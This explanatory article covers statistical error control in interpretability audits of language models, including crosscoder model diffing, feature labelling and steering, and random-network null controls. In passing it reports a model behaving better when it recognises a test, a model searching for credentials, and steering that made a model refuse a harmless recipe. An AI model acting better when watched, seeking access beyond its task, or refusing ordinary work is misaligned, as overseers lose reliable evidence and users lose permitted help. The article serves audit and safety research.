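# Triage and False Discovery Control in Interpretability Audits of AI Models

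## Why an audit can raise thousands of flags and confirm few of them

In an interpretability audit, auditors examine the internals of an AI model, usually a language model, for signs of behaviour that its developer did not intend or does not know about. Ordinary safety tests grade a model's answers to prompts, so they catch only the risks that somebody thought to test for. They are also less reliable when a model recognises a test and behaves better than it otherwise would. Reading the model's internal computation gives auditors another source of evidence.

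Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an audit of this kind. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looked for internal patterns whose response to prompts that tempt the model to misbehave had grown stronger during training. One pattern, which the researchers labelled "fake or suspicious content", seemed to track whether the model took the situation for a test. When they suppressed this and related patterns, the model became more likely to act unethically. Anthropic concluded that such audits should be a standard part of safety testing before release.

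A flag is a feature or behaviour that an automated tool marks as worth investigating. Most flags are never confirmed. According to Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a single comparison of two models can produce thousands of flags, of which perhaps a small fraction matter. The tools produce so many because of the way they break a model into parts.

### Activations, features and dictionaries

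A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds a list of numbers for that token, called its activations. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) examined mid-sized models in which this list has 3,584 or 4,096 entries.

Researchers mostly work from a hypothesis set out in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) rather than trying to read these numbers one at a time. Under this hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, and the activations reach further along that direction when the concept is present. Such a direction is called a feature once a tool has found it. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, but it has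 room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Models appear to use these extra directions to store more concepts than they have dimensions.

To find the directions, researchers train a second network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activations *x* into a strength *f*ᵢ(*x*) for every feature *i* in the dictionary, and nearly all of these strengths are zero. The decoder then multiplies each strength by that feature's direction *d*ᵢ and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get a reconstruction *x̂*. Training minimises

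‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) ‖*d*ᵢ‖

where the first term punishes a bad reconstruction and the second charges a price for every active feature. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. The names come afterwards, often from another language model that reads the passages on which a feature fires most strongly.

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65% of the features never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens, which still leaves nearly 12 million that did.

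A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns one dictionary for two models at once. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) explains that each feature has a single strength on a given text but two directions, one for each model. If the direction for the older model shrinks to zero length, the feature seems to belong to the newer model alone. Crosscoders are therefore well suited to model diffing, which means comparing two models to find what one has or does that the other does not.

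Dictionaries for audits are smaller than Anthropic's largest but still big. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives tens of thousands of features as typical, Wu and Che used 65,536, and Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used 131,072. An auditor who wants to know which features fire more on deceptive answers than on honest ones has no reason to favor any particular feature, so they test all of them. With a dictionary the size of Wu and Che's, that means 65,536 statistical tests.

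### Four questions about a flag

Suppose that a tool flags a feature with the label "deceptive intent", which seems to be present in a new model and absent from its predecessor. Before acting on the flag, an auditor needs answers to four questions:

1. **Chance or artefact:** is the pattern more than luck or a by-product of the tool?
2. **Description:** is the label right?
3. **Cause:** does the feature change what the model does?
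4. **Concern:** is that behaviour a problem?

A flag can fail at any of them, and "false positive" means something different each time.

On chance or artefact, a false positive is a pattern that is not in the model. Luck produces some of these, and more data will usually expose them. Artefacts are more stubborn. Minder and colleagues compared the base version of Google's Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, and a standard crosscoder marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model. Most of them were present in both. The training penalty charges for the length of each direction, so it can shrink the base model's direction to nothing even though the concept is there, or the crosscoder can express the same concept in the base model through other entries. Running the crosscoder on more text would not have helped, since the same penalty would have produced the same error. (Tools of several kinds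 will even find plausible explanations in networks with random weights, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, document.)

A false positive on description is a real pattern with the wrong name. Templeton and colleagues checked a few features by having Claude 3 Opus rate how well about a thousand passages per feature fitted the proposed label. The fit was very good when a feature fired strongly but looser when it fired weakly. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded a little to other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers had more trouble measuring whether a feature fires on all the text its label covers, and they had picked these features for their straightforward meanings. Wu and Che treat every automatically generated name as a hypothesis, because it may be too broad, combine several meanings, or rest on a superficial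 cue in the text.

When an audit is looking for the cause of a behaviour, a false positive is a feature that tracks a concept correctly but doesn't influence that behaviour. Researchers usually test for influence by steering, which adds the feature's direction to the running model, or by ablation, which removes the feature. A positive result doesn't show how much the feature matters in ordinary use. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit, suppressing the test-awareness features changed behaviour. But in 1,000 responses that Anthropic took from an earlier snapshot of the model without intervening on it, the features' natural activity only weakly predicted which responses were misaligned.

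Even a good label doesn't establish which way steering a feature will change behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a case in which researchers steered a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" during an episode where the model had searched for credentials. Turning the feature down reduced the searching. Turning it up moderately also reduced it, because the model began to refuse the task.

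A flag can also be a false positive because the finding, though correct, calls for no action. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, but warned against reading much into their existence, since knowing about lies is different from telling them. A model that can summarise a spy novel presumably needs some representation of deceit. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. The developer quite possibly wanted this behaviour, and auditors cannot use a statistical test to determine whether it is a cause for concern.

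This makes published error rates hard to compare. Jiralerspong and Bricken use synthetic data, where they know the truth, and count a feature as a false positive if it is marked as exclusive to one model but is actually shared or matches no concept. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) judges by behaviour, and reports a false-positive rate of zero because the method found features that change behaviour in each of its ten test models. That rate is calculated per model, so it does not show that every feature the method listed was genuine.

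### What a test at the 0.05 level lets through

A statistical test of a flag starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that the effect being tested for is absent. The p-value is the probability of getting evidence at least as strong as that observed if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers often accept a finding when its p-value is below 0.05. This rule is tolerable for a single test, because when there is nothing to find, it gives a false positive one time in twenty.

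An uncorrected significance threshold can produce many false positives when there are thousands of tests. In the best-known demonstration, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They then tested each voxel, a small cube of the scanned volume, for a response to the photographs. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed at p < 0.001, a stricter level than 0.05. None passed after either of two standard corrections for the number of tests. In the journal version of the study, Bennett, Baird and colleagues counted 260 brain-scan papers of the relevant type in *NeuroImage* for 2008, and 67 of them had made no such correction.

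In the salmon example, every null hypothesis was true. An audit is harder to interpret because some flags may be real. In an invented example, a tool raises 10,000 flags, of which 100 are real, where "real" depends on the question the test addresses. The test accepts flags with p < 0.05 and has 80% power, which is the probability that it accepts a real flag. On average, it accepts 80 of the 100 real flags and 5% of the 9,900 false ones, which is 495.

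The auditor now has 575 accepted flags. Precision, the share of accepted flags that are real, is 80/575, or about 14%. Recall, the share of real problems that the test accepts, is 80%. The test worked as designed. A p-value below 0.05 means that a false flag had less than a 5% chance of producing a result at least this strong. People often misread it as a 5% chance that the flag is false, but here 86% of the accepted flags are false.

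The difference comes from the base rate, the proportion of flags that were real to begin with:

| Real flags among 10,000 | Real flags accepted | False flags accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 10 | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |

Recall is the same in every row, but the work per discovery grows as real flags become rarer. A reviewer goes through between one and two accepted flags for each real one when 1,000 are real, about seven when 100 are, and more than sixty when only 10 are. The auditor does not know which row applies and can infer little from the length of the list, which is 575 with 100 real flags and about 508 with 10. Even with no real flags, the list would have about 500 entries. *Towards Accurate Estimation of the Proportion of True Null Hypotheses* makes the same calculation for a comparison of 10,000 genes between two identical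 conditions.

### Error rates for a whole list

One remedy is to require stronger evidence for every flag. The family-wise error rate is the probability of accepting at least one false flag in the audit, and in the running example it is practically 100%. Dividing the 0.05 level by the number of tests lowers it to at most 5%, and a flag then needs a p-value below 0.000005. This removes nearly all the false flags, but also most of the real ones. If the test statistic follows a bell curve and all real flags are equally strong, power falls from 80% to about 4%, so the auditor finds about 4 of the 100 real problems.

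Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a less strict standard. If one audit accepts *R* flags and *V* of them are false, its false discovery proportion (FDP) is *V*/*R*, or 0 when it accepts none. In the running example, the FDP is 495/575, or 86%. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of the FDP over repeated audits.

Benjamini and Hochberg intended their method partly for screening. A chemist who screens compounds for a possible drug wants many candidates and can tolerate some false leads, but too many would burden the confirmatory work that follows. For safety audits, Jiralerspong and Bricken accept more false positives in return for higher recall, because they think missing a feature does more harm than raising a superfluous flag. That is reasonable as long as someone has time to clear the superfluous flags, but with 10 real flags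 in 10,000, it is far from obvious that anyone does.

The FDR is an average, so controlling it does not guarantee a low FDP in any particular audit. Benjamini and Hochberg point out that no method could guarantee this every time, because if every null hypothesis is true, accepting even one flag makes the FDP 100%. In that situation the FDR equals the probability of accepting any flags. If the FDR is held at 5%, up to one in twenty audits of a model with nothing wrong will therefore accept some flags, all of them false.

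Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, simulated 10,000 datasets of 10,000 features each, with no real effects, and applied Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure at the 5% level. Many of the features were correlated, as they are in real biological data. More than 95% of the datasets gave no findings, as the procedure is meant to ensure. In the rest, false findings sometimes made up a fifth of all features, or about 2,000, because correlated features tend to cross the significance threshold together. In real metabolite data with shuffled labels, where the correlations are stronger, false findings at times made up about 85% of the features.

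The features in a model's dictionary are also likely to fire together, and Jiralerspong and Bricken built correlated activity into their synthetic data to make it realistic. When features are correlated, even 2,000 accepted flags can all be false.

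## How automated tools raise and filter flags

Tools that raise flags usually work in stages. They collect activations, learn a dictionary of features, mark some features as suspicious and have a language model describe each one. They then score the descriptions, filter them by topic and test the remaining features by steering. Every stage can add false flags or lose real ones, and later stages catch only some of these mistakes.

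Jiralerspong and Bricken give enough detail to follow flags through the whole process. They compared models with different architectures, which is harder than comparing two versions of one model because the two sets of activations don't share coordinates. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from the American company Meta, with Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. They also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

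### Collecting activations

The researchers first ran both models on the same text, half of it from web pages and half from conversations with chatbots, and recorded activations from a middle layer of each model. This gave them 100 million pairs of activations per comparison.

Pairing activations from two models takes some care because models divide text into tokens differently. Llama might treat "1989" as one token, while Qwen splits it into "198" and "9". A program adds tokens to whichever piece of text is shorter until the two match, then keeps each model's activations for the last token in its piece. In a test on 1,000 texts, it aligned more than 99%. Most of the failures were chats containing special characters, such as emoji or curly quotation marks.

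The main risk at this stage is omitting features. A feature can enter the dictionary only if something in the text activates it, so a dictionary built from a general sample of web pages and chats will probably miss a behaviour that depends on a rare trigger.

### Reserving part of the dictionary for each model

A standard crosscoder learns all its features together, and researchers look for the exclusive ones afterwards. They compare the lengths of a feature's two directions, *d*ᴬ for model A and *d*ᴮ for model B:

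*R* = ‖*d*ᴬ‖ / (‖*d*ᴬ‖ + ‖*d*ᴮ‖)

A value near 1 suggests that the feature belongs to model A, a value near 0 that it belongs to model B, and a value near 0.5 that both models share it. In practice, even the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had an average *R* of only 0.89. The training objective also favours shared features, because they reduce the reconstruction error for both models.

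Jiralerspong and Bricken's alternative, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), divides the dictionary before training starts. Of its 131,072 features, 6,554 (5%) are for model A alone, another 6,554 are for model B alone, and the remaining 117,964 are shared. The DFC reconstructs model A's activations from A's own features and the shared ones, and does the same for B. Training minimises the sum of the two errors:

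‖*x*ᴬ − *x̂*ᴬ‖² + ‖*x*ᴮ − *x̂*ᴮ‖²

plus a small term that revives features which have stopped firing. A feature reserved for A has a direction of exactly zero length in B, so its *R* is always 1.

This makes exclusivity a design choice. The researchers set the partition at 5% of features, and training tends to fill those 6,554 places however many differences there are between the models. The number of features in the partition therefore does not indicate how many real differences exist, which is one reason to run the same tool on two identical models as a control.

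To test the partition's benefits and drawbacks, Jiralerspong and Bricken built synthetic activations from 2,048 known concepts, about 5% of them exclusive to one model or the other. They counted a concept as recovered if some feature pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.8). The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when there were more concepts than dictionary entries, as is probably the case in real models. In most settings it also produced more false positives. False positives that match no concept are likely to get poor descriptions, so they should be easier to remove than misplaced shared concepts.

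On real activations, the DFC and the standard crosscoder did equally well on the usual quality measures. Both explained about 82% of the variance, and about 5% of their features were dead, meaning they had not fired for 10 million tokens. But such measures are weak evidence that the features are meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that partly random baselines are competitive with fully trained autoencoders on four key metrics.

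### Checking that a feature belongs to one model

Real models come with no list of true concepts, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score. They trained a separate map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant, to translate directions from one model's activation space into the other's. To score a Llama feature, they steered Llama with the original direction and Qwen with the translated one, using open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?" Claude Opus 4.1 then rated the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating.

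The researchers sampled 500 features from each category and dropped those that were dead, hard to interpret or without a clear steering effect. Among the rest, the DFC's exclusive features clustered at the maximum score of 5. The standard crosscoder's most lopsided features did worse, with many scoring 1.

A bad translation can produce the same high score as a genuine difference between the models. In one of the paper's examples, a feature for floating islands made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases such as "the user is the user." Claude rated the effects as completely different, so the feature received a 5. But Qwen can almost certainly write about floating islands, so a bad translation may explain the score. Other features with perfect scores respond to hiking trails, severe winter weather, marriage customs involving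 dowries, and Django, a tool for building websites.

Jiralerspong and Bricken limit their claim to representations. They define an exclusive feature as a direction with no direct linear counterpart in the other model, though the other model may still encode the concept in another way. This definition is reasonable, but being exclusive in this sense is far from enough to make a feature something an auditor would want to report.

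### Describing features and scoring the descriptions

At this point a feature consists of a direction and a number. To describe it, the program finds the ten passages that activate the feature most strongly and marks the tokens responsible. Claude Opus 4.1 then writes a short description of what the marked tokens have in common. Describing and scoring the features took about 500,000 queries per comparison.

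The program scores each description by giving it to Claude with 20 passages, ten from among the feature's strongest and ten random, and asking which passages match. The detection score is the share Claude gets right, and Jiralerspong and Bricken call a feature interpretable if its score is at least 0.8. Few features pass by luck, because a judge guessing at random would get 16 or more of the 20 right only about 0.6% of the time.

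The test is much worse at catching descriptions that are too broad. Suppose a feature fires only on passages about Hong Kong's political status, and the description is "text about China". Ten random passages will rarely mention China, so Claude can sort all 20 correctly and give the description a perfect score. To expose the mistake, the test would need passages about China that don't make the feature fire.

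*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) tests explanations with near misses, which are sentences similar to those that activate a feature but that do not activate it. It finds that these sentences are better at proving an explanation wrong, and that automatic explanations tend to be too broad and to ignore features with several unrelated meanings. The paper also improves explanations by dividing them into components and refining them step by step. One feature in the Llama–Qwen comparison could have benefited from this method, because its description combines the persecution of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, with objectivist philosophy.

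An accurate label can also mislead an auditor about the effect of steering, as with the Mythos Preview feature for risky code. Claude described one Qwen feature as terms related to human rights issues, dissent and the persecution of activists in China. When the researchers turned the feature up, Qwen produced government propaganda, though an auditor might expect from the label that Qwen would become more critical of the Chinese government. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* describes a related problem, in which features that appear to represent reasoning may track simpler cues that occur alongside it. Steering those features barely changed benchmark results.

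Newer tools work without example passages. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to describe a feature directly from its direction, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for turning activations into text. These tools may avoid some of the bias that comes from looking only at the passages that activate a feature most strongly, but an auditor would still need to test their output.

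### Filtering by topic

The Llama–Qwen comparison left more than 9,000 interpretable features, too many to analyse by hand. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore had Claude judge whether each feature related to potentially harmful content or behaviour. The prompt lists topics such as discrimination, censorship, deception, violence and sexual content, and ends with "any other concerning behavioral patterns". Its example of a harmful feature is one for advice to avoid gluten, dairy or sugar. The researchers deliberately set a low threshold, in line with their preference for high recall.

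| Features reserved for | Total | Active | Active and interpretable | Flagged by topic | Presented with clear steering effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6,553 | 5,929 | 5,129 | 251 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6,553 | 5,178 | 4,133 | 351 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 6,533 | 6,505 | 5,376 | 185 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6,533 | 6,532 | 5,455 | 276 | 2 |

(The totals differ slightly from 6,554 because the paper gives the size of the partition in three ways.)

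Filtering out dead and poorly described features removed only about a quarter of the features. The topic filter then removed about 95% of the remaining 20,093, leaving 1,063. The researchers present eight of these as having clear interpretations and steering effects. They do not report how many of the 1,063 they steered, so eight is a minimum count of real findings, and precision cannot be calculated from it.

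The filter selects for alarming subjects without any information about whether the two models behave differently. Of the 351 flagged Llama features, 141 concern sexual content and 96 concern violence. Many subjects appeared in both exclusive partitions of the same comparison, including hacking, medical misinformation and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

When Jiralerspong and Bricken prompted the models on these subjects, both models refused in similar ways. The crosscoder may have wrongly marked shared features as exclusive. The researchers also suggest that the two models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms, which would make the features exclusive in the technical sense. In either case, an auditor looking for differences in behaviour has nothing to report. The researchers say that most features their method marks as exclusive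 capture no meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend the method only as a first screen before verification.

The topic filter can also miss real problems. It relies entirely on the description, so it would discard a harmful feature with a bland description. The American exceptionalism feature's description, for example, begins with "comparative or descriptive claims about nations", which could easily have been mistaken for geography. An auditor could estimate how many problems the filter misses by examining a random sample of the roughly 19,000 interpretable features that Claude did not flag.

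### What survived steering

To steer a model, Jiralerspong and Bricken add a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations at every token:

*x*′ = *x* + α · *s*ₘₐₓ · *d*

Here *s*ₘₐₓ is the feature's highest activation in the training data, so α = 1 adds the feature at that strength and a negative α pushes the model in the opposite direction.

The clearest result comes from a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Without steering, Qwen refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. It gives a more truthful account when the feature is turned down and defends the government when it is turned up. The researchers repeated the test on 30 prompts about sensitive subjects and had Claude rate the answers. Alignment with the government's positions rose and fell with α while the answers stayed coherent. Steering had almost no effect on Llama. The DeepSeek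 model had a similar feature, and three narrower Qwen features produced official positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad.

Turning up the American exceptionalism feature in Llama made the model assert American superiority, but turning it down had no interpretable effect. The feature may have little influence on Llama's ordinary answers. If so, the result is better evidence of what Llama can be pushed to say than of what it normally says.

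The researchers also checked whether these two features were specific to one country. When they steered the models on questions about other countries, the answers drifted to the Communist Party or the United States. Asked to describe India, Llama began by describing America. This counts against the idea that the features represent propaganda or national pride in general, but the India test used α = 10, ten times the strongest natural activation.

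In GPT-OSS-20B, turning down the copyright feature made the model attempt song lyrics and book passages that it would otherwise refuse. It invented most of the text and became much less coherent. Turning the feature up made it refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. A second feature made the model call itself ChatGPT, but it did so reliably only at strengths that had already damaged its answers.

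Features for the origins of COVID-19 and for conflicts involving Native Americans looked relevant to differences between Llama and Qwen, but they failed at this stage because steering them had no consistent effect. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that they are correlates or fragments of broader features.

Anthropic presents the CCP feature as an example of an "unknown unknown", a risk that nobody had thought to test for. That label is generous, since earlier work on censorship in a DeepSeek model had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect ideological features. They had not known about the difference in copyright refusals, so the copyright feature is better evidence that the method can discover something new.

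### Whether the same features come back

Crosscoder training starts from random numbers, so a different seed can produce a different dictionary. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the Llama–Qwen DFC three times with the 5% partition, changing only the seed. They also trained one version with a 1% partition and one with 3%.

| Feature | Three seeds, 5% partition | All five runs |
|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
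| American exceptionalism | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Chinese lending ("debt trap") | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

Anthropic's announcement covers all five runs, with the CCP alignment feature appearing in "five out of five" and the American exceptionalism feature in "four out of five." Those runs differ in partition size as well as seed, so the three-seed column is a cleaner measure of whether a finding repeats. But three runs are a very small sample, and finding a feature in two of them is compatible with a true recovery rate anywhere from about 10% to 99%.

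The counts also depend on how the researchers match features between runs. In the 3% run, they apparently matched American exceptionalism to a feature described as political rhetoric with strong claims about American politics and achievements. A stricter reader might not have counted that as a match.

Five other features, including those for COVID-19 origins and Native American history, each appeared under only one of the three seeds. The two models were the same each time, so each feature is either an artefact of the run that found it or something real that the other runs missed. An auditor who trains a single crosscoder cannot tell which features would reappear with a different seed. The repeated runs all compared Llama with Qwen, so they don't show whether the copyright feature is stable.

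### Comparing answers instead of activations

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an auditor could simply have a language model read two models' answers and list the differences. The paper uses answers from pairs of models to 1,000 real user prompts. In the simple method, Gemini 2.5 Flash notes the differences between each pair of answers, a clustering program groups similar notes, and Gemini summarises each group as a hypothesis such as "model A gives shorter answers".

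The competing method, adapted from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), runs the same answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a sparse autoencoder attached, and looks for features that activate more often on one model's answers than on the other's. Both methods therefore analyze only the text of the answers, not the internals of the models being compared. The study tests autoencoders as a way to analyze text, so its results do not carry over directly to crosscoders.

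Kempf and colleagues scored each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. Its frequency is the share of prompts on which either model shows the behaviour, and its accuracy is the share of those cases in which the expected model shows it more strongly. Earlier work combined the two as frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1), which can hide differences that matter to an auditor. A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and is always stronger in the expected model scores 0.1, the same as one that appears on every prompt but is stronger in the expected model only 55% of the time.

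The first test used a model that researchers had trained on risky financial advice, which made it more broadly misaligned. Both methods detected the harmful advice. The simple method's flag for it had 100% accuracy and applied to about 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%). Only the simple method detected that the model's answers were shorter after the training, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

The second model had been trained to assume that its user is a woman. Both methods missed this and instead flagged shorter and poorer answers, which were real side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues found that the assumption hardly ever showed in answers to these prompts. They think access to the model's internals might have revealed it.

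In the third test, the methods compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found undocumented changes in style. For example, the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The simple method described this change as greater use of tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters.

Across the three tests, the methods were about equally accurate and their hypotheses applied about as often. The simple method's hypotheses were more abstract and usually held up better on the data that had produced them. This is a considerable advantage for an auditor with limited time, because "gives dangerous advice" needs less interpretation than a list of connecting words. It seems sensible to run the simple method first and use internal methods for what it cannot detect, such as tendencies that do not show in the answers. Kempf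 and colleagues warn that neither method has been stress-tested enough to serve as a safety audit on its own.

### How a developer chooses features before release

As of March 2026, Anthropic had not yet applied the DFC to frontier models. For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit, it used a simpler method, comparing a snapshot from early in post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant) with the final model. The researchers trained one sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and checked that it worked about equally well on other snapshots. They discuss a feature numbered 1,016,802, so the autoencoder probably had more than a million features.

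The researchers narrowed down the features by ranking them. For each of several sets of prompts, they measured how much each feature's average activation had changed between the snapshots. The system card lists the ten largest increases for each of six sets, four of which tempt the model into misconduct such as blackmail or financial crime. Many of the 60 entries concern the form of the text, such as colons in data files, word fragments and programming syntax. The researchers singled out four features, for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety, and replaced the automatic labels with their own.

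Two other sets of prompts served as rough controls. Activations changed very little on ordinary documents, and most of the large changes on random chat questions related to conversation formatting. This makes it less likely that the four features had grown stronger on all text, but the ranking does not estimate how many features would have changed as much by chance.

For the steering tests, Anthropic added six more autoencoder features, found by what it calls ad hoc methods, and four directions computed from pairs of contrasting prompts, bringing the total to 14 directions. On 100 tempting scenarios, the unsteered model never misbehaved. Suppressing some of the directions raised the rate of misbehaviour to as much as 8 or 9%, while suppressing ten randomly chosen features left it at zero. The steering evidence is therefore much stronger than the selection method. It supports the claim that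 some of these directions matter, but doesn't show how many others among the million features would have mattered too.

Anthropic has continued to use such tools. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) has a section on comparing models' internals. The card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) covers large-scale monitoring of internal activations during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

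## Measuring how often a tool flags nothing

In the running example, the test accepted 5% of the false flags because its p-values were assumed to be correct. A p-value depends on what a tool's scores look like when there is nothing to find, and nobody knows this in advance for a sparse autoencoder, a crosscoder or an AI agent. Until someone measures those scores, an auditor cannot control the false discovery rate or any other error rate. For example, the maximum exclusivity score of 5 in Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparison could be rare or common among features that two models share.

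Auditors usually measure how often a tool raises false flags with a null control, which is a run of the same tool where no real finding is possible. Every flag in that run is false, so the auditor can count them and see how high they score. The hard part is making sure there is nothing to find. Each kind of control removes something different, so a flag that scores higher than those from one control may not score higher than those from another.

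### Shuffled labels

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 answers, half deceptive and half honest, and scores every feature by how much more strongly it fires on the deceptive ones. To build a null control, the auditor randomly shuffles the labels among the answers and recomputes the scores. This breaks the features' link to the labels but leaves the activations unchanged, so features that fire together still do. Thousands of repetitions take little compute, because the model doesn't have to run again.

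Shuffling the labels is a good control for luck, but it can remove too much. If the deceptive answers are longer, a feature for long answers will score much higher on the real labels than on shuffled ones, because shuffling breaks the labels' connection with length as well as with deception. The auditor can shuffle only among answers of similar length, which controls for length but not for differences nobody thought of. If each prompt has ten answers that all share a label, the auditor should also shuffle the labels in blocks of ten. Otherwise the null scores will be too small and the real ones will look stronger than they are.

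A test against shuffled labels also can't show whether the model has learned anything. A feature that fires on the word "lie" might pass just as easily in an untrained network.

### A network with random weights

Méloux and colleagues demonstrated this with BERT, an early language model from Google. They gave it random weights, passed 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation correlated with whether the review was positive. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, also predicted the sentiment of unseen sentences more accurately than guessing.

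The dead salmon is an imperfect comparison, because its false findings disappeared after a correction for the number of tests. The random BERT probably did contain information about sentiment. It turns a given word into the same random vector every time, so a review containing "awful" produces different activations from one containing "superb". It would be a mistake to conclude that BERT had learned to represent sentiment, but correcting for multiple tests would not prevent that mistake.

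Méloux and colleagues propose a different null hypothesis. A researcher runs the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and checks whether the trained network does better than they do, instead of checking whether it beats guessing. They tried this on three tasks, with 20 randomised networks for each:

- **Sentiment:** with 1,000 review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the randomised networks.
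- **Parts of speech:** only the middle layers passed, and the effects were much smaller than they had looked beside a simple baseline.
- **Geography:** the probes predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open model. The randomised copies kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, and these already held some geography. By its final layers, the trained model was clearly ahead.

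The sentiment result is weaker evidence against BERT than it appears. With 20 null networks, a layer must beat all of them to reach p < 0.05, so one random network that scores high by chance can make the layer's result non-significant. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, and a larger set of null networks might have confirmed that advantage.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the control to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. They made one version by redrawing every weight matrix at random with the original's mean and variance, and another by doing the same but keeping the trained embeddings. A third version was the model before its first training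 step. In a separate control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, so the same word had a different input each time it appeared.

A Llama model described 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge whether passages had the right tokens marked. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, and only the noise control scored close to chance. The trained and randomised scores differed more in the smallest models. However, features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the randomised models stayed tied to one or a few.

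Critics blamed the scoring method. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online forum thread, one commenter pointed out that single-word features are the easiest to describe and predict, and that the features sampled from random networks in the paper's appendix were of this kind. The thread also quotes an earlier control from *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023). They trained a dictionary on a one-layer model with random weights and found many single-word features, such as "span" and "file", but could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

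The two sides disagree less than it might seem. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may capture more from trained models than from random ones, but that a high average score doesn't prove it. The critics' explanation offers auditors little reassurance, because pipelines such as Jiralerspong and Bricken's use similar scores to decide which features to keep. A feature that fires only on the word "bomb" would get a clear description, a high score and a flag for violence, even in an untrained network. Running the whole pipeline on a randomised copy of the model would show how many such flags to expect.

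*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomises part of the autoencoder and leaves the model unchanged. In one baseline, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point throughout training. Such baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits to the model, while fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. A score of 0.90 on automated interpretability is therefore weak evidence that the directions are right. The results don't show that the trained features are meaningless, because the baselines could still learn a good deal, including when each feature should fire.

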